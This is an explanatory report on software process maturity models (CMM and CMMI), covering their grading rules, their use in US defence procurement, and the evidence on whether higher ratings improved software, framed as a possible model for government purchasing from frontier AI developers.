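# Government purchasing and graded maturity assessments as a lever on AI developers' safety practices

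## What is a maturity assessment, and how can a government buyer use one?

A government that orders a large software system has to choose a supplier before the software exists, so it cannot inspect what it is buying. It can compare prices, read proposals and ask how earlier projects went. It can also inspect how the supplier works, including whether the company plans its projects, checks its own output, tracks changes and learns from its mistakes. A maturity model is a scale for grading these practices, and a maturity assessment is the examination that places an organisation on that scale.

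The best-known scale is the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began developing in 1986 to help the US government judge its software contractors. A successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), is still in use. Both are based on the idea that the quality of a software product depends in large part on the quality of the process that produced it. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) lists this idea as a premise rather than a finding.

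Governments now also buy from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The relevant practices are testing models for dangerous capabilities (such as helping to build a biological weapon), protecting model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model), controlling how the company uses its models internally, and reporting incidents. Customers see the finished model but very little of this work, so here again they have trouble judging a supplier's practices from its product.

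### The five levels

*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) defines process maturity as the extent to which a process is explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled and effective. An organisation receives a single rating from 1 to 5.

Level 1, "Initial", has no requirements, so every organization starts there. An organization at this level may have excellent staff, and its products may well work, though they are often late and over budget. Typically, a project abandons its plan at the first crisis and goes back to coding and testing. A forceful manager may keep a project disciplined, but that discipline is lost when the manager leaves.

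At Level 2, "Repeatable", each project has basic management controls. For example, the team follows a written procedure to estimate the size of the software, using records from earlier projects, noting its assumptions and having someone review the result. Without such a procedure, estimates can vary widely because nobody has compared the assumptions behind them. At this level, two projects in the same company may still work in quite different ways.

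Level 3, "Defined", requires a standard process for the whole organisation, which each project adapts to its own needs. It also includes peer review, in which colleagues routinely examine one another's designs and code for defects.

At Level 4, "Managed", the organisation sets numerical quality goals, collects measurements from every project in a shared database and learns what the normal range looks like. Suppose reviewers usually find about ten defects in a module of a certain size and one team reports two. A Level 4 manager has reason to ask whether the code is unusually good or the review was careless.

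At Level 5, "Optimizing", teams also systematically trace defects to their causes, change the process to prevent similar mistakes, and pass the change on to other projects.

The CMMI kept the five levels but renamed two of them. "Managed" now means Level 2, and Level 4 is "Quantitatively Managed", so the numbers are safer to use than the names. The scale is ordinal, so Level 4 ranks above Level 2 but is not necessarily twice as good. Paulk and colleagues expected the move from Level 1 to Level 2 to take several years, and each step after that about two years.

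According to Paulk and colleagues, higher maturity levels let people outside a project see more of the work. At Level 1 the work is a black box, with requirements going in and a product coming out. At Level 2 it becomes a series of black boxes with checkpoints between them, and at Level 3 the work inside each box is also visible. They also expected that as an organisation moved up the levels, its projects would land closer to their cost and delivery targets, results would vary less around those targets, and the targets would become more ambitious. These expectations were largely conjecture for Levels 4 and 5, because so few software organisations had reached them by 1993 that the descriptions of those levels drew mainly on analogy with other industries.

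### From evidence to a grade

In a maturity assessment, staff at the site fill in a questionnaire, and a trained team tallies the answers to decide what to investigate. The team then visits to interview people and read documents. Afterwards, it produces a list of strengths and weaknesses and a profile of which areas of work pass. When a company commissions an assessment for its own improvement, the process is meant to be collaborative. Defence buyers ran a version on bidders called a Software Capability Evaluation, which is closer to an audit because money depends on the outcome and the team wants documents to back up what people tell it.

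The *CMM Appraisal Framework* (Software Engineering Institute, 1995) set minimum standards for both sorts of assessment. A team needed at least 25 years of combined technical experience. Each observation needed support from more than one independent source, and some of that support had to come from the people who did the work or from records of it. For example, the minutes of a design review are better evidence of how the work went than a policy document, which shows how managers want it to go.

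Assessors grade an organisation by process area, a group of related practices that belongs to a single level. Configuration management, for example, is a Level 2 area. It means controlling the versions of a product so that everyone knows which version is approved and nobody makes an unrecorded change. Each area has goals, and the listed practices are the expected way to meet them, though assessors may accept an alternative that achieves the same result.

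Under SCAMPI, the Software Engineering Institute's (2001) method for CMMI assessments, an organisation that does not satisfy one goal fails the whole process area. Its maturity level then follows "mechanically" from the area ratings. This is the highest level for which the organisation satisfies every applicable area at that level and below.

The arithmetic has odd consequences. The 2010 edition of the model, *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, contains 22 process areas. Seven belong to Level 2, eleven to Level 3, and two each to Levels 4 and 5. A company that wants Level 3 therefore has to satisfy 18. Take four imaginary firms:

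| Firm | Level 2 areas satisfied (of 7) | Level 3 areas satisfied (of 11) | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 | Level 2 |
| B | 6 | 11 | 17 | Level 1 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 17 | Level 2 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 18 | Level 3 |

Firm B lacks only configuration management, but because that is a Level 2 area, B stays at Level 1, below firm A, which has fewer than half as many areas in place. Firm C has as many areas in place as B, but it keeps its Level 2 rating because the one it lacks is a Level 3 area, such as risk management. (Firm D has also had to bring its seven Level 2 areas up to the Level 3 standard by basing them on the organisation-wide process.) A firm has little room to argue that a missing area is irrelevant to its business. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMMI v1.2 Upgrade Training, Module 3* (2006), supplier agreement management was the only area of the development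 model that assessors could set aside as not applicable.

The argument for such a harsh rule is that each level supports the next. Paulk and colleagues argue that a company without management discipline will sacrifice its engineering practices as soon as the schedule slips, which is exactly when the project needs them. On that view, firm B's eleven Level 3 areas are less solid than they look. This is persuasive for project planning, since a team with an impossible deadline will skip its peer reviews. It is harder to see why a weakness in managing subcontractors, for example, should cancel the credit for a good training programme. The original 1987 scheme was less strict. It required a firm to satisfy 80% of all the questions at a level and 90% of the most important ones, thresholds that Humphrey and colleagues called arbitrary.

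A single number also leaves out useful detail. In 1995 the Software Engineering Institute made the rating of areas compulsory but left the overall level optional, arguing that the level alone gives "minimal visibility" into how an organisation works. The CMMI also offers a profile that grades each process area from 0 to 3. Firm B's profile would show one gap in an otherwise strong record, which a careful buyer would want to know about. But profiles make it harder to rank bidders, especially if each company has chosen different areas to work on, and the single level has survived partly because it makes comparison easy.

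### Four things a grade can describe

The numbered levels in safety and security schemes can measure very different things. A CMM level describes an organisation's process. A car's crash-test stars describe a product's tested properties, and the AI equivalent would be a score for how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A safe's burglary rating describes security against a given attacker, measured by how long the door holds against someone with particular tools. The equivalent for a frontier developer would describe whether a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could steal its model's weights. Health authorities sort viruses and bacteria into risk groups by the harm they can do. A grade for the danger of a model's capabilities works the same way, so a higher number means more danger.

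Maturity is a grade of an organisation's process, which can differ from the quality or safety of its products. Paulk and colleagues concede that Level 1 organisations often build products that work, and a company with exemplary procedures can train an extremely dangerous model. The company's maturity bears on whether it would notice the danger and then do what its own rules require. *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* requires an organisation to have processes that cover the relevant work but sets no performance targets, so a CMMI level does not certify any result. A buyer cannot learn from a maturity level whether a hostile state could copy a set of weights, but might learn whether the developer reviews access rights every month or only after something has gone wrong.

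### What a buyer can do with a level

The bluntest tool is an eligibility requirement, which bars a company below the stated level from bidding or from receiving the contract. ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) includes sample wording that requires a provider to hold Level 3 already or reach it by the time of the award. Such a rule is easy to state and check, but because the scoring is strict, one weak process area can shut a supplier out. ISACA, the professional association that has owned the CMMI since 2016, tells buyers to cite the current Version 3.0 and no longer cite 1.3.

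A buyer can instead score the assessment as one factor in choosing a supplier, alongside price and technical merit. Humphrey and colleagues intended something close to this. The request for proposals would announce that assessments would count, one team would visit all the contenders so that it interpreted the questions consistently, and the team would give its results to the officials advising on the choice. This approach lets the buyer pick a company with a better design and a somewhat weaker process, but it puts less pressure on suppliers, since one that expects to win on other grounds can ignore the assessment score.

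Both tools become much less effective once the contract is signed, so a buyer can add a clause that requires later checks. Humphrey and colleagues proposed that the contract include any of the supplier's improvement plans that mattered to the purchase. Paulk and colleagues describe evaluations that buyers repeat during the work, and whose results can help set award fees, the part of the payment that depends on performance. ISACA's sample wording requires subcontractors to maintain their level for the life of the contract. An ordinary CMMI rating expires after three years, so someone has to keep checking. ISACA adds that the rating must belong to the part of the company that will do the work, since an unrelated division may have earned it.

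Any of these tools can fail to make a product better or safer at three points: the buyer may not demand a level, the supplier may not change its practice in response, or the changed practice may not improve outcomes.

The requirement fails if the buyer is not willing to enforce it. If an agency needs a particular supplier more than the supplier needs the agency, the agency may waive the requirement, or the supplier may not bid.

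A supplier facing a firm demand can produce the documents that assessors ask for without changing how it works. The CMMI Institute, which owns the scheme, has long known about a milder form of this problem. Its *Introduction to CMMI Appraisals* warns that organisations benefit from reaching a level only when they are pursuing a larger objective, not the level itself. That makes purchasing policy difficult, because an eligibility requirement gives every bidder a reason to pursue the level for its own sake.

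Even a sincere change of practice may not improve outcomes if the assessment lists the wrong practices for the work. The CMM's practices describe normal behaviour on large government software projects. Most new frontier models are unprecedented systems, and Paulk and colleagues acknowledged that such systems make results harder to predict even for a mature organisation. They still expected a mature organisation to catch its problems earlier.

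## How did the US Defense Department use the CMM on its software suppliers?

The scheme began with the Air Force, which in the 1980s was contracting out more of its software and struggling to tell which companies could do the work. Its aircraft also increasingly depended on code. *Selecting a Software Capability Evaluation for Weapons Acquisition* (Raguindin, 1994) reports that the Vietnam-era F-4 Phantom had almost no code, the F-16D had about 236,000 lines, and planners expected the next fighter to need at least five million. Many programmes ran late and over budget, and some delivered software that did not do what the contract specified. Buyers compared bidders on price, schedule, technical approach and past performance, but did not check whether a company's working methods could deliver what it promised.

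In December 1984 the Air Force founded the Software Engineering Institute, and two years later Watts Humphrey joined it from IBM, where he had run software development. Humphrey recalled in *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004) that the original aim was to identify competent people, but that every Air Force project was in trouble no matter who did the work. His group therefore wanted a tool that would push contractors to work better as well as help the Air Force choose between them.

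### The 1987 questionnaire

The first version of that tool was a list of 101 yes-or-no questions. Eighty-five covered organisation and process, and the answers to these determined the company's maturity level. These included whether the company had a formal procedure for estimating the size of a program, and whether it controlled who could change the code. The other 16 covered tools, such as software that generates test data. The answers to those determined a separate grade, Stage A for inefficient technology or Stage B for basic technology, which the later CMM did not include.

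Assessors started with the 33 questions for Level 2, 12 of which were starred as especially important. A project had to answer yes to at least 80% of all the questions and 90% of the starred ones, which meant at least 27 yeses, including 11 starred ones. A project with 31 yeses could still fail if it answered no to two starred questions, such as whether it had a formal procedure for estimating size and whether it had one for estimating cost. To test for Level 3, the assessors pooled the Level 2 and Level 3 questions and applied the same percentages, and they continued in this way up to Level 5. They averaged the results from several projects to get a level for the whole organisation.

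Humphrey and colleagues assumed that past practice predicts future performance. Because there are exceptions, they wanted buyers to consider a bidder's plans for improvement as well as its current maturity level. They also warned buyers not to require a process document as a contract deliverable merely because the questionnaire mentioned it. A company could challenge a finding before the visiting team left the site.

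They published the questions in the hope that contractors would improve as they prepared. But contractors could also prepare by learning the answers. Jesse Martak, who had led a development group in Westinghouse's defence business, told Koch that the questionnaire was "easy to cram for".

The Institute responded by replacing the questionnaire with a full description of good practice. By 1991 it was training government teams to judge bidders against goals and practices for each process area, and it released the first version of the CMM that August. It also began to train and authorise lead assessors, experienced software professionals who led the assessments that companies commissioned themselves. The rest of the team, usually three to seven people, came from the company being assessed. For a Software Capability Evaluation, the government supplied the whole team.

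### A Software Capability Evaluation during a competition

*Conducting Software Capability Evaluations* (Fife, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1994) gives the most detailed account of these visits. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, wrote the guide for the agency developing missile defences, after colleagues had served as technical advisers on several of the agency's evaluations.

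In response to the request for proposals, each bidder submitted profiles of six to nine of its projects. For each project, it answered the questionnaire and noted the evidence for every "yes". It also supplied organisation charts, a sample development plan and an improvement plan of no more than 15 pages.

The agency then assembled a team from more than one military service or government organisation. At least three members needed software development experience, and at least one needed extensive experience of buying software. Every member took a four-day course at the Software Engineering Institute and had to disclose any financial interest in the bidders.

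The team chose three projects from the profiles. It looked for current work similar in size and type to the proposed contract, at the same site and under the same quality managers. If the bidder wanted to be the prime contractor, the team preferred projects that the bidder had led in that role, since a subcontractor may have been following another company's methods. The bidder learned of the selection only about two working days before the visit.

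The visit took three days. On the first day, both sides gave short briefings and the team began interviews, which lasted about 75 minutes for the person running a project's software and 45 for a developer. The interviews were private, and the team promised not to attribute comments to anyone. All the team's members attended every interview because they would later have to agree on the findings. In the evenings they compared notes and planned how to check their first impressions against further interviews and documents. Interviews stopped by noon on the third day, and the team finished its report before leaving the site.

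The report rated each process area as acceptable or unacceptable and listed strengths, weaknesses and planned improvements. In one sample finding, a bidder's peer reviews are unacceptable because they are informal and only some projects hold them. The finding lists the inspection of a few critical modules as a strength, but the rating is still unacceptable.

Officials comparing the bids then needed a way to score them, and Fife and colleagues offered a sample colour scheme for Air Force purchases that used eight process areas. Four were basic: project management, project planning, quality assurance and configuration management. The other four were training, peer reviews, standards and procedures, and having a group responsible for the company's software process.

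| Colour | Basic areas acceptable (of 4) | Other areas acceptable (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 4 | At least 2 |
| Yellow | At least 3 | No minimum |
| Red | Fewer than 3 | No minimum |

For the Army they suggested points instead, one for each acceptable area, with the other four areas counting only if at least three of the basic ones were acceptable. The same findings could favour different companies depending on which service was buying. Suppose one bidder passes three basic areas and all four others, while a rival passes all four basic areas and two others. The first gets seven points and the rival six, but under the colour scheme the rival is rated green and the first bidder yellow.

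After the award, the team briefed the winner in detail but gave losing bidders only a general overview. This limited what the losers could learn from the exercise, although they had the most reason to change. The guide recommended evaluating the winner again every one to two years and, on suitable contracts, paying it extra for moving up a level. Prime contractors also had to evaluate their own subcontractors every year.

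The evaluations took a lot of work, and different agencies were soon evaluating the same companies. *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection* (1998), a Defense Department paper, set out a system for storing the findings so that other buyers could use them. A bidder would describe what had changed since the last evaluation, and the new team would check those changes. Under this system, each buyer could treat the findings as a separate factor in the award, a general consideration or evidence of risk.

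### From an optional tool to a Level 3 goal

At first, each programme's manager decided whether to hold an evaluation. In June 1993 the Air Force became the first service to require evaluations, for software-heavy projects that met certain criteria. Raguindin notes that the Air Force allowed either the Software Engineering Institute's method or its own, which also covered systems engineering. Army regulations also came to require evaluations of contractors, according to *DOD Information Technology* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

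A department-wide rule followed on 26 October 1999, in a memorandum from J. S. Gansler, the under secretary in charge of acquisition. Every contractor developing or upgrading software for the department's largest acquisition programmes, known as ACAT I, had to undergo an evaluation covering the business unit that would do the work. Gansler encouraged buyers to reuse results less than two years old.

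This memorandum made Level 3, or an equivalent under another approved method, the department's "goal", though people often describe it as a requirement. Companies had to be evaluated, but one that fell short could still win the contract if the programme manager approved its plan and schedule for fixing its weaknesses. The arrangement stayed close to what Humphrey and colleagues had proposed in 1987, when they asked buyers to take improvement plans into account.

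The policy also left out much defence software. Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official who was by then an executive at a large contractor, complained in a 2002 speech that it did not cover typical defence IT projects of around $100 million, where he thought most failures occurred. In his view, most defence software still came from less mature organisations. Nearly every large contractor had at least one unit at Level 4 or above, but programme managers often did not require the unit doing the work to be at Level 3. Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002), which reported the speech, adds that civilian agencies were much less strict, even on projects worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

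Mosemann also thought the buyers were a problem, because a programme office with little grasp of software would not understand what a mature contractor was doing or why it cost money. GAO found support for this concern inside the department. The Army and Air Force units it examined had long-standing programmes for improving their own software work, but the Defense Logistics Agency had scrapped its programme to save money. The department was asking more of its largest suppliers than of some of its own offices, but when GAO recommended making such improvement programmes compulsory, the department replied that this would be premature.

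The 1999 policy lasted almost exactly three years. On 30 October 2002 the department cancelled its main acquisition rules and issued shorter interim guidance, which did not mention process maturity. Joe Jarzombek, the official responsible for software-intensive systems, explained the new position that December in a set of slides, *Using CMMI with Defense Acquisition* (Jarzombek, 2002). The objectives he listed for the department included leaving companies free to choose a model and letting buyers consider bidders regardless of what an independent assessment had found. He thought it unlikely that policy would ever name a particular model. A survey of the major programme offices had found that they had carried out the old policy, though parts of it needed clarifying, and the slides do not present it as a failure.

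That same December, Congress passed a law aimed mainly at the buyers. It required the military services, and the defence agencies that ran major software programmes, to improve how they acquired software, and it required the department to set criteria for selecting contractors. Those criteria were still unfinished more than a year later, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), which also estimated that the department might be spending $8 billion a year on reworking software because of quality problems, out of $21 billion spent on development. In 2009 GAO reported that the department had revised its guidance, as the law required, to put more weight on contractors' past performance. Air Force buyers had already considered past performance, among other things, before the CMM existed.

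### How far did suppliers climb?

In 1993 the Software Engineering Institute's profile of assessed organisations covered 156, only one of which had reached Level 5. By 2002 the profile covered 1,638, and a separate list showed 86 organisations claiming Level 5.

These numbers cannot show how far a typical defence supplier climbed. The 86 are companies that chose to publish a rating, and the Institute did not vouch for their claims, so dividing 86 by 1,638 would not give a meaningful share. The profiles also include only organisations that underwent an assessment. A company expecting a poor result has good reason to avoid an assessment, and one that drops its improvement programme may never appear again. Government bodies and their contractors fell from 65% of the 1993 profile to 31% of the 2002 one. Their number grew about fivefold, from roughly 100 to 500, while the number of other organisations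 grew about twentyfold. A rising average could therefore reflect strong newcomers as easily as improvement among the original suppliers. Measuring that improvement would require results from repeated assessments of the same companies, and the Institute kept individual results confidential.

Moving up the CMM's levels was slow. Koch reported in 2004 that companies took seven years on average to go from Level 1 to Level 5, an average that necessarily leaves out companies that never reached Level 5. An assessment alone cost about $100,000, and building the processes it examined cost many times more. For a large defence contractor, the assessment fee was small compared with the contracts at stake, but a start-up might have to turn down work while it built its procedures.

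A company that already worked in a disciplined way could move faster. George Jackelen argued in CrossTalk (2007), a journal for defence software engineers, that an organisation with competent project management could earn Level 2 within six months. Much of such a company's effort goes into demonstrating what it already does, so the time it takes to gain a level is a poor guide to how much its work has changed.

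### Private buyers and Level 5

By the early 2000s the CMM had spread well beyond defence. American and European companies were sending software work abroad, especially to India, and had to choose among dozens of firms they had never dealt with. A firm's maturity level gave them a quick way to narrow the choice.

These buyers often wanted a higher level than the Pentagon did. Dennis Callahan, chief information officer of the insurer Guardian Life, told Koch that Level 5 had once set a supplier apart but was now "a condition of getting into the game". Guardian might still consider a start-up at Level 3 or 4, but would need much more convincing. Suppliers had noticed the demand. In 2002, Route Fifty published a sample of 13 organisations that claimed Level 5. Five were Indian operations, including those of IBM and Hewlett-Packard.

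Private buyers also checked much less than defence teams, which spent three days at a bidder's site examining projects they had picked themselves. Most private customers accepted the rating a supplier claimed. The head of ICICI Infotech, an Indian supplier that claimed Level 5, told Koch that fewer than 10% of customers asked for any proof. A rating usually rested on a sample of 10% to 30% of a company's projects, yet suppliers commonly presented it as covering the whole company. The original CMM also set no expiry date for ratings. Even without any cheating, a buyer could therefore be relying on an old assessment of a different part of the business.

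### What US contracts require today

When Koch wrote, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) was preparing to replace the original CMM with the CMMI, which the Defense Department had sponsored and which combined software with systems engineering. Under the new scheme, assessors had to file a statement of which projects and parts of the organisation they had examined, and the SEI reviewed each assessment for irregularities. Version 1.2, released in August 2006, also broadened the sampling of projects, partly to give buyers more confidence in the ratings. The model had begun as a government-funded research project, but Carnegie Mellon later moved it into a separate body, the CMMI Institute. ISACA then bought that institute and now earns money from the model's use.

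The model is still widely used. ISACA counts nearly 14,000 organisations assessed between 2019 and 2023, across many countries and industries. The current model has eight versions, called domains, including one for safety and one for security. The US Food and Drug Administration supports a voluntary programme based on the model for medical-device makers.

US government contracts now appear to require a maturity level only where the purchasing office writes one into a particular solicitation. ISACA reports that defence and civilian agencies still do this for their most critical work. Its 2025 handbook for buyers would probably cite a current general rule if there were one, but the latest it includes is the Gansler memorandum, which it reprints in full without mentioning that the Defense Department replaced the policy in 2002.

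It is unclear how many contracts include such a clause. ISACA puts their value at more than $378 million, or $1.7 trillion over the life of the contracts, but the second figure is about 4,500 times the first, and no ordinary contract length could explain that gap. To check a rating, the handbook tells buyers to ask each bidder for the assessment's number and expiry date, the statement of what it covered, the final findings and a report on the company's performance. That is more evidence than most private customers asked for in 2004, but the buyer still relies on an assessment that the supplier arranged, whereas the Pentagon once sent its own team.

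## Did higher ratings mean better software?

When the Air Force began to rate its bidders, nobody had tested whether highly rated companies delivered better software. Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1996), in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods*, observed that software organisations had faced pressure to reach Level 3 without adequate evidence for the model's assumptions. Researchers studied the question over the next 15 years or so, and most of their findings favour the model. But they could only study companies that agreed to share their records, and much of the most detailed evidence seems to come from one company.

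### Thirty products from one company

Many managers assumed that better quality would take more time. Some had told the Software Engineering Institute, "I'd rather have it wrong than have it late." Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, tested this trade-off on 30 software products from one large IT company. They found that higher maturity was associated with better quality and more work, but that the better quality saved more time and effort than the extra work added.

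*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the data and the method. One division of the company wrote the products, about 3.5 million lines of code in total, between 1984 and 1996 as parts of a system for planning materials. The researchers judged quality by the number of defects testers found, and adjusted for each product's size and complexity and for how ambiguous the customer's requirements were.

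In their model, maturity affects effort in two ways. Plans, reviews and records take time, which adds effort directly. They also prevent defects, so the team spends less time on rework. In simplified form:

ln(quality) = a + 1.589 × ln(maturity) + adjustments

ln(effort) = b − 0.61 × ln(quality) + c × ln(maturity) + adjustments

Because the equations use logarithms, the coefficients work as percentages. A 1% rise in maturity went with a 1.589% rise in quality, and a 1% rise in quality went with a 0.61% fall in effort. The direct cost of the extra process is c. (The 1.589 is the figure that Agrawal and Chari, in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (2007), give for this research, and the 0.61 is from the 1998 paper.)

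If the division moves from Level 2 to Level 3, which the model treats as a 50% rise in maturity, quality rises by a factor of about 1.9. A job that would have taken 1,000 person-days then takes about 675, before counting the extra reviews and records. Those would have to add almost half of the 675 to cancel the saving, and Harter and colleagues found that the saving was larger than the added effort. Calendar time also fell, by 0.45% for each 1% rise in quality.

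The example shows how the two effects combine, but it is a poor forecast because the model does arithmetic on levels that only show rank order. It would count the step from Level 4 to Level 5 as a rise of only 25%. The 1998 paper also reports that each round of improvement at the division raised quality less than the previous one.

Some support groups benefited too. *Benefits of CMM-Based Process Improvements for Support Activities* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) tracked four of them, about 30 people in total, from 1988 to 1993. A one-level rise in maturity went with 526 fewer person-hours per quarter in configuration management and 1,109 fewer in computer operations, together roughly three full-time jobs. Quality assurance and senior management showed no significant change, perhaps because extra monitoring used up the time they saved on rework. The savings come from a single move,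 from Level 2 to Level 3, and the estimates adjust only for the amount of code, so anything else that changed at about the same time, such as new computers, could look like an effect of maturity.

Harter and Slaughter's *Process Maturity and Software Quality* (2000) followed just over 30 products from development through the customer's acceptance tests and into everyday use. Higher maturity was associated with better quality at each stage, although its direct link with quality in use was near the threshold of statistical significance. Products that were good early on also tended to be good later. Based on the paper's coefficients, about half of the link between maturity and quality in use was indirect, through quality at the earlier stages. This fits the CMM's premise that a team has to build quality in from the start because testing at the end cannot add it.

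### Were the remaining defects less serious?

A company can cut its defect count by catching misspelled labels while leaving in faults that crash the system. Hewlett-Packard's improvement programme reduced defects relative to the amount of code by a factor of six in nine years, but critical and serious ones by a factor of only 2.5. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) cite this example in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* and then examine whether the CMM did better.

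The researchers had records of 7,545 defects from 20 years of work on one inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code. Testers found 6,190 of these before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 afterwards. The developer rose from Level 1 to Level 5 over the period. They estimated how likely a defect was to be severe, meaning that it crashed the program or stopped an important function from working.

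| Type of project | Severe share before acceptance, Level 1 → Level 5 | Severe share in use, Level 1 → Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% → 53% | 80% → 26% |
| Smaller | 58% → 61% | 79% → 33% |
| Larger | 69% → 44% | 81% → 20% |
| Simpler | 61% → 60% | 77% → 37% |
| More complex | 66% → 45% | 83% → 17% |
| Clearer requirements | 64% → 47% | 78% → 24% |
| More ambiguous requirements | 63% → 59% | 82% → 29% |

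The results for software in use are impressive and hold for every type of project. Before acceptance, only some types benefited. Smaller and simpler projects gained nothing at that stage, which makes sense if the CMM mainly helps people coordinate. Projects with ambiguous requirements gained little, presumably because a careful process does little for a team that does not know what the customer wants.

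The data are unusually good for this field, because outside teams assessed the developer's maturity and the customer checked the defect records, including the severity ratings. But the finding for defects found before acceptance depends heavily on the statistical adjustments, since the raw correlation between maturity and severity was almost zero (−0.009). For defects found in use, the correlation was −0.15, which is weak but clear. About half of the defects came from work at around Level 2 or below, so the estimates for Level 5 rest on less data. The table also shows shares of defects, and a company can lower its share of severe defects by recording more trivial ones.

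A developer that works on one system for 20 years also learns a great deal about it, whatever its maturity level. Harter and colleagues found no significant effect of team experience or staff turnover. The developer dropped from Level 3 to Level 2 in the thirteenth year and returned to Level 3 a year later. This helps separate the effect of maturity from the effect of time, but one brief drop is not conclusive.

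These five papers each describe the systems integration division of an IT company working on a large system to manage materials or stock. They appear to cover the same division, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

### Comparisons across companies

Other researchers compared many companies, usually with less detail on each. In *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, Clark (2000) used data from 161 projects and tried to separate the effect of maturity from other influences on effort. Each one-level rise in maturity was associated with 4% to 11% less effort. If that held at every step, a company that climbed from Level 1 to Level 5 would reduce its effort by 15% to 37%.

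This is far less than some figures circulating at the time. Rifkin (2001), in *Climbing the SEI CMM Makes a Difference on Software Projects*, reported that a typical business application could save 75% of its development costs by moving from Level 1 to Level 2. Clark's estimate is the safer guide, because companies at different levels also differ in their staff, tools and type of work, and in a simple comparison the effects of those differences are counted as effects of the CMM. Even Clark's data may have been unreliable. According to El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, Clark's earlier research on the subject used questionnaires to measure both maturity and results.

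The study closest to government purchasing, *A Correlational Study of the SEI's Capability Maturity Model* (Flowe and Thordahl, 1994), began as a master's thesis by two Air Force captains. The Air Force had proposed that every bidder on its software contracts hold Level 3, and Flowe and Thordahl noticed that nobody had substantial data to support the rule. They matched contractors' ratings, which ran from Level 1 to Level 3, with the cost and schedule records of past contracts, and found that contractors with higher ratings performed better on both.

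The figures came from the records of real contracts rather than from memory. But the two captains measured cost and schedule against the plan, so a contractor that sets a realistic budget and meets it will score well even if its software is no cheaper than anyone else's. A buyer that has had years of overruns would still value such a contractor. The study did not measure defects and has no data on Levels 4 and 5.

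The Software Engineering Institute surveyed people whose organisations had already been assessed, and Goldenson and colleagues report answers from 138 people in 56 organisations in the United States and Canada. At Level 3, 80% rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at Level 1. The figures for staff morale were 60% and 23%. Everyone at Level 3 rated their product quality as good or excellent, but so did about three-quarters of those at Level 1. The link between maturity level and meeting budgets was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction was lower at Level 2 than at Level 1.

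These opinions came from people who knew their organisation's level, many of whom had worked hard to raise it. The researchers tried to reduce this bias by including project managers and senior developers as well as the staff who ran the improvement programme. The groups gave similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but a successful assessment may have made all of them more positive.

At least one study found no strong evidence that maturity improved performance. El Emam and Goldenson describe the study, in which McGarry and colleagues examined 15 projects within a single company. The results were all in the expected direction, and a modest benefit such as the one Clark found would be easy to miss with so few projects.

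Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four companies at Level 5, the top of the scale. They tested whether staff skill, changing requirements, schedule pressure and other factors affected effort, defects and calendar time. Only the size of the software had a significant effect. Using size alone, they predicted effort and calendar time to within about 12% on average for projects held back from the analysis, though their predictions of defects were off by about 49%. They concluded that the main benefit of high maturity is consistency, one of the original predictions for the CMM.

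The study's data cannot establish this, because they include no projects from lower maturity levels. Only 28 projects had complete information on every factor, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of staff skill. The companies supplied their own figures and picked projects whose size was easy to report. Nearly all the projects were business applications, which may have made them more predictable from the start.

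### The survey of 89 applications

Koch reported in 2004 that Reasoning, a company that inspected software automatically, had examined 89 applications and found no difference in average defect rate between companies that claimed a CMM level and those that did not. Companies claiming Level 5 had the highest average defect rate.

Reasoning then sent the code back to its developers for repair and inspected it again. Only the code from companies with a CMM level had improved. A disciplined process should have this effect, since it requires someone to record each fault, assign it and check the fix. On this evidence, the rated companies were no better at avoiding mistakes, but they were better at correcting those pointed out to them.

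The survey's advantage over most of the other studies is that a single inspector examined everyone's code. When companies count their own defects, a careful company may look worse because it searches harder. However, the companies reported their own levels, and some of these claims may have been false. Koch does not say how many of the 89 applications came from Level 5 companies, or whether Reasoning adjusted for differences in size and difficulty. If Level 5 companies took on harder work, their code could contain more defects despite a better process.

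Inspecting code also misses many of the worst faults. Harter and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most severe defects generally began as mistakes in the requirements, the next most severe were mostly design errors, and coding errors tended to be minor. The CMM's planning and design reviews are aimed at requirements and design errors. A program can be free of coding errors and still do the wrong thing, which inspecting the code alone would probably not reveal. The survey therefore does not refute the severity study, but it is a good reason not to treat Level 5 as a guarantee of clean code.

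The Software Engineering Institute did not claim that a high rating guaranteed good software. Jay Douglass, its director of business development, told Koch that a Level 5 organisation could produce software that "might be garbage", but that hiring one was much less risky than hiring a company at a lower level. Rick Harris, who managed software development at OnStar, a General Motors subsidiary, had to have his staff teach a manager at a Level 5 supplier how to write a test plan. The supplier also fell far behind on a project without telling him.

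### Chosen and compelled improvement

Good companies may seek ratings because they expect to do well. If so, ratings could help a buyer identify good companies even if the rated practices didn't make them better. That is enough for choosing between bidders, but a buyer that wants to raise standards across an industry needs the practices themselves to improve software.

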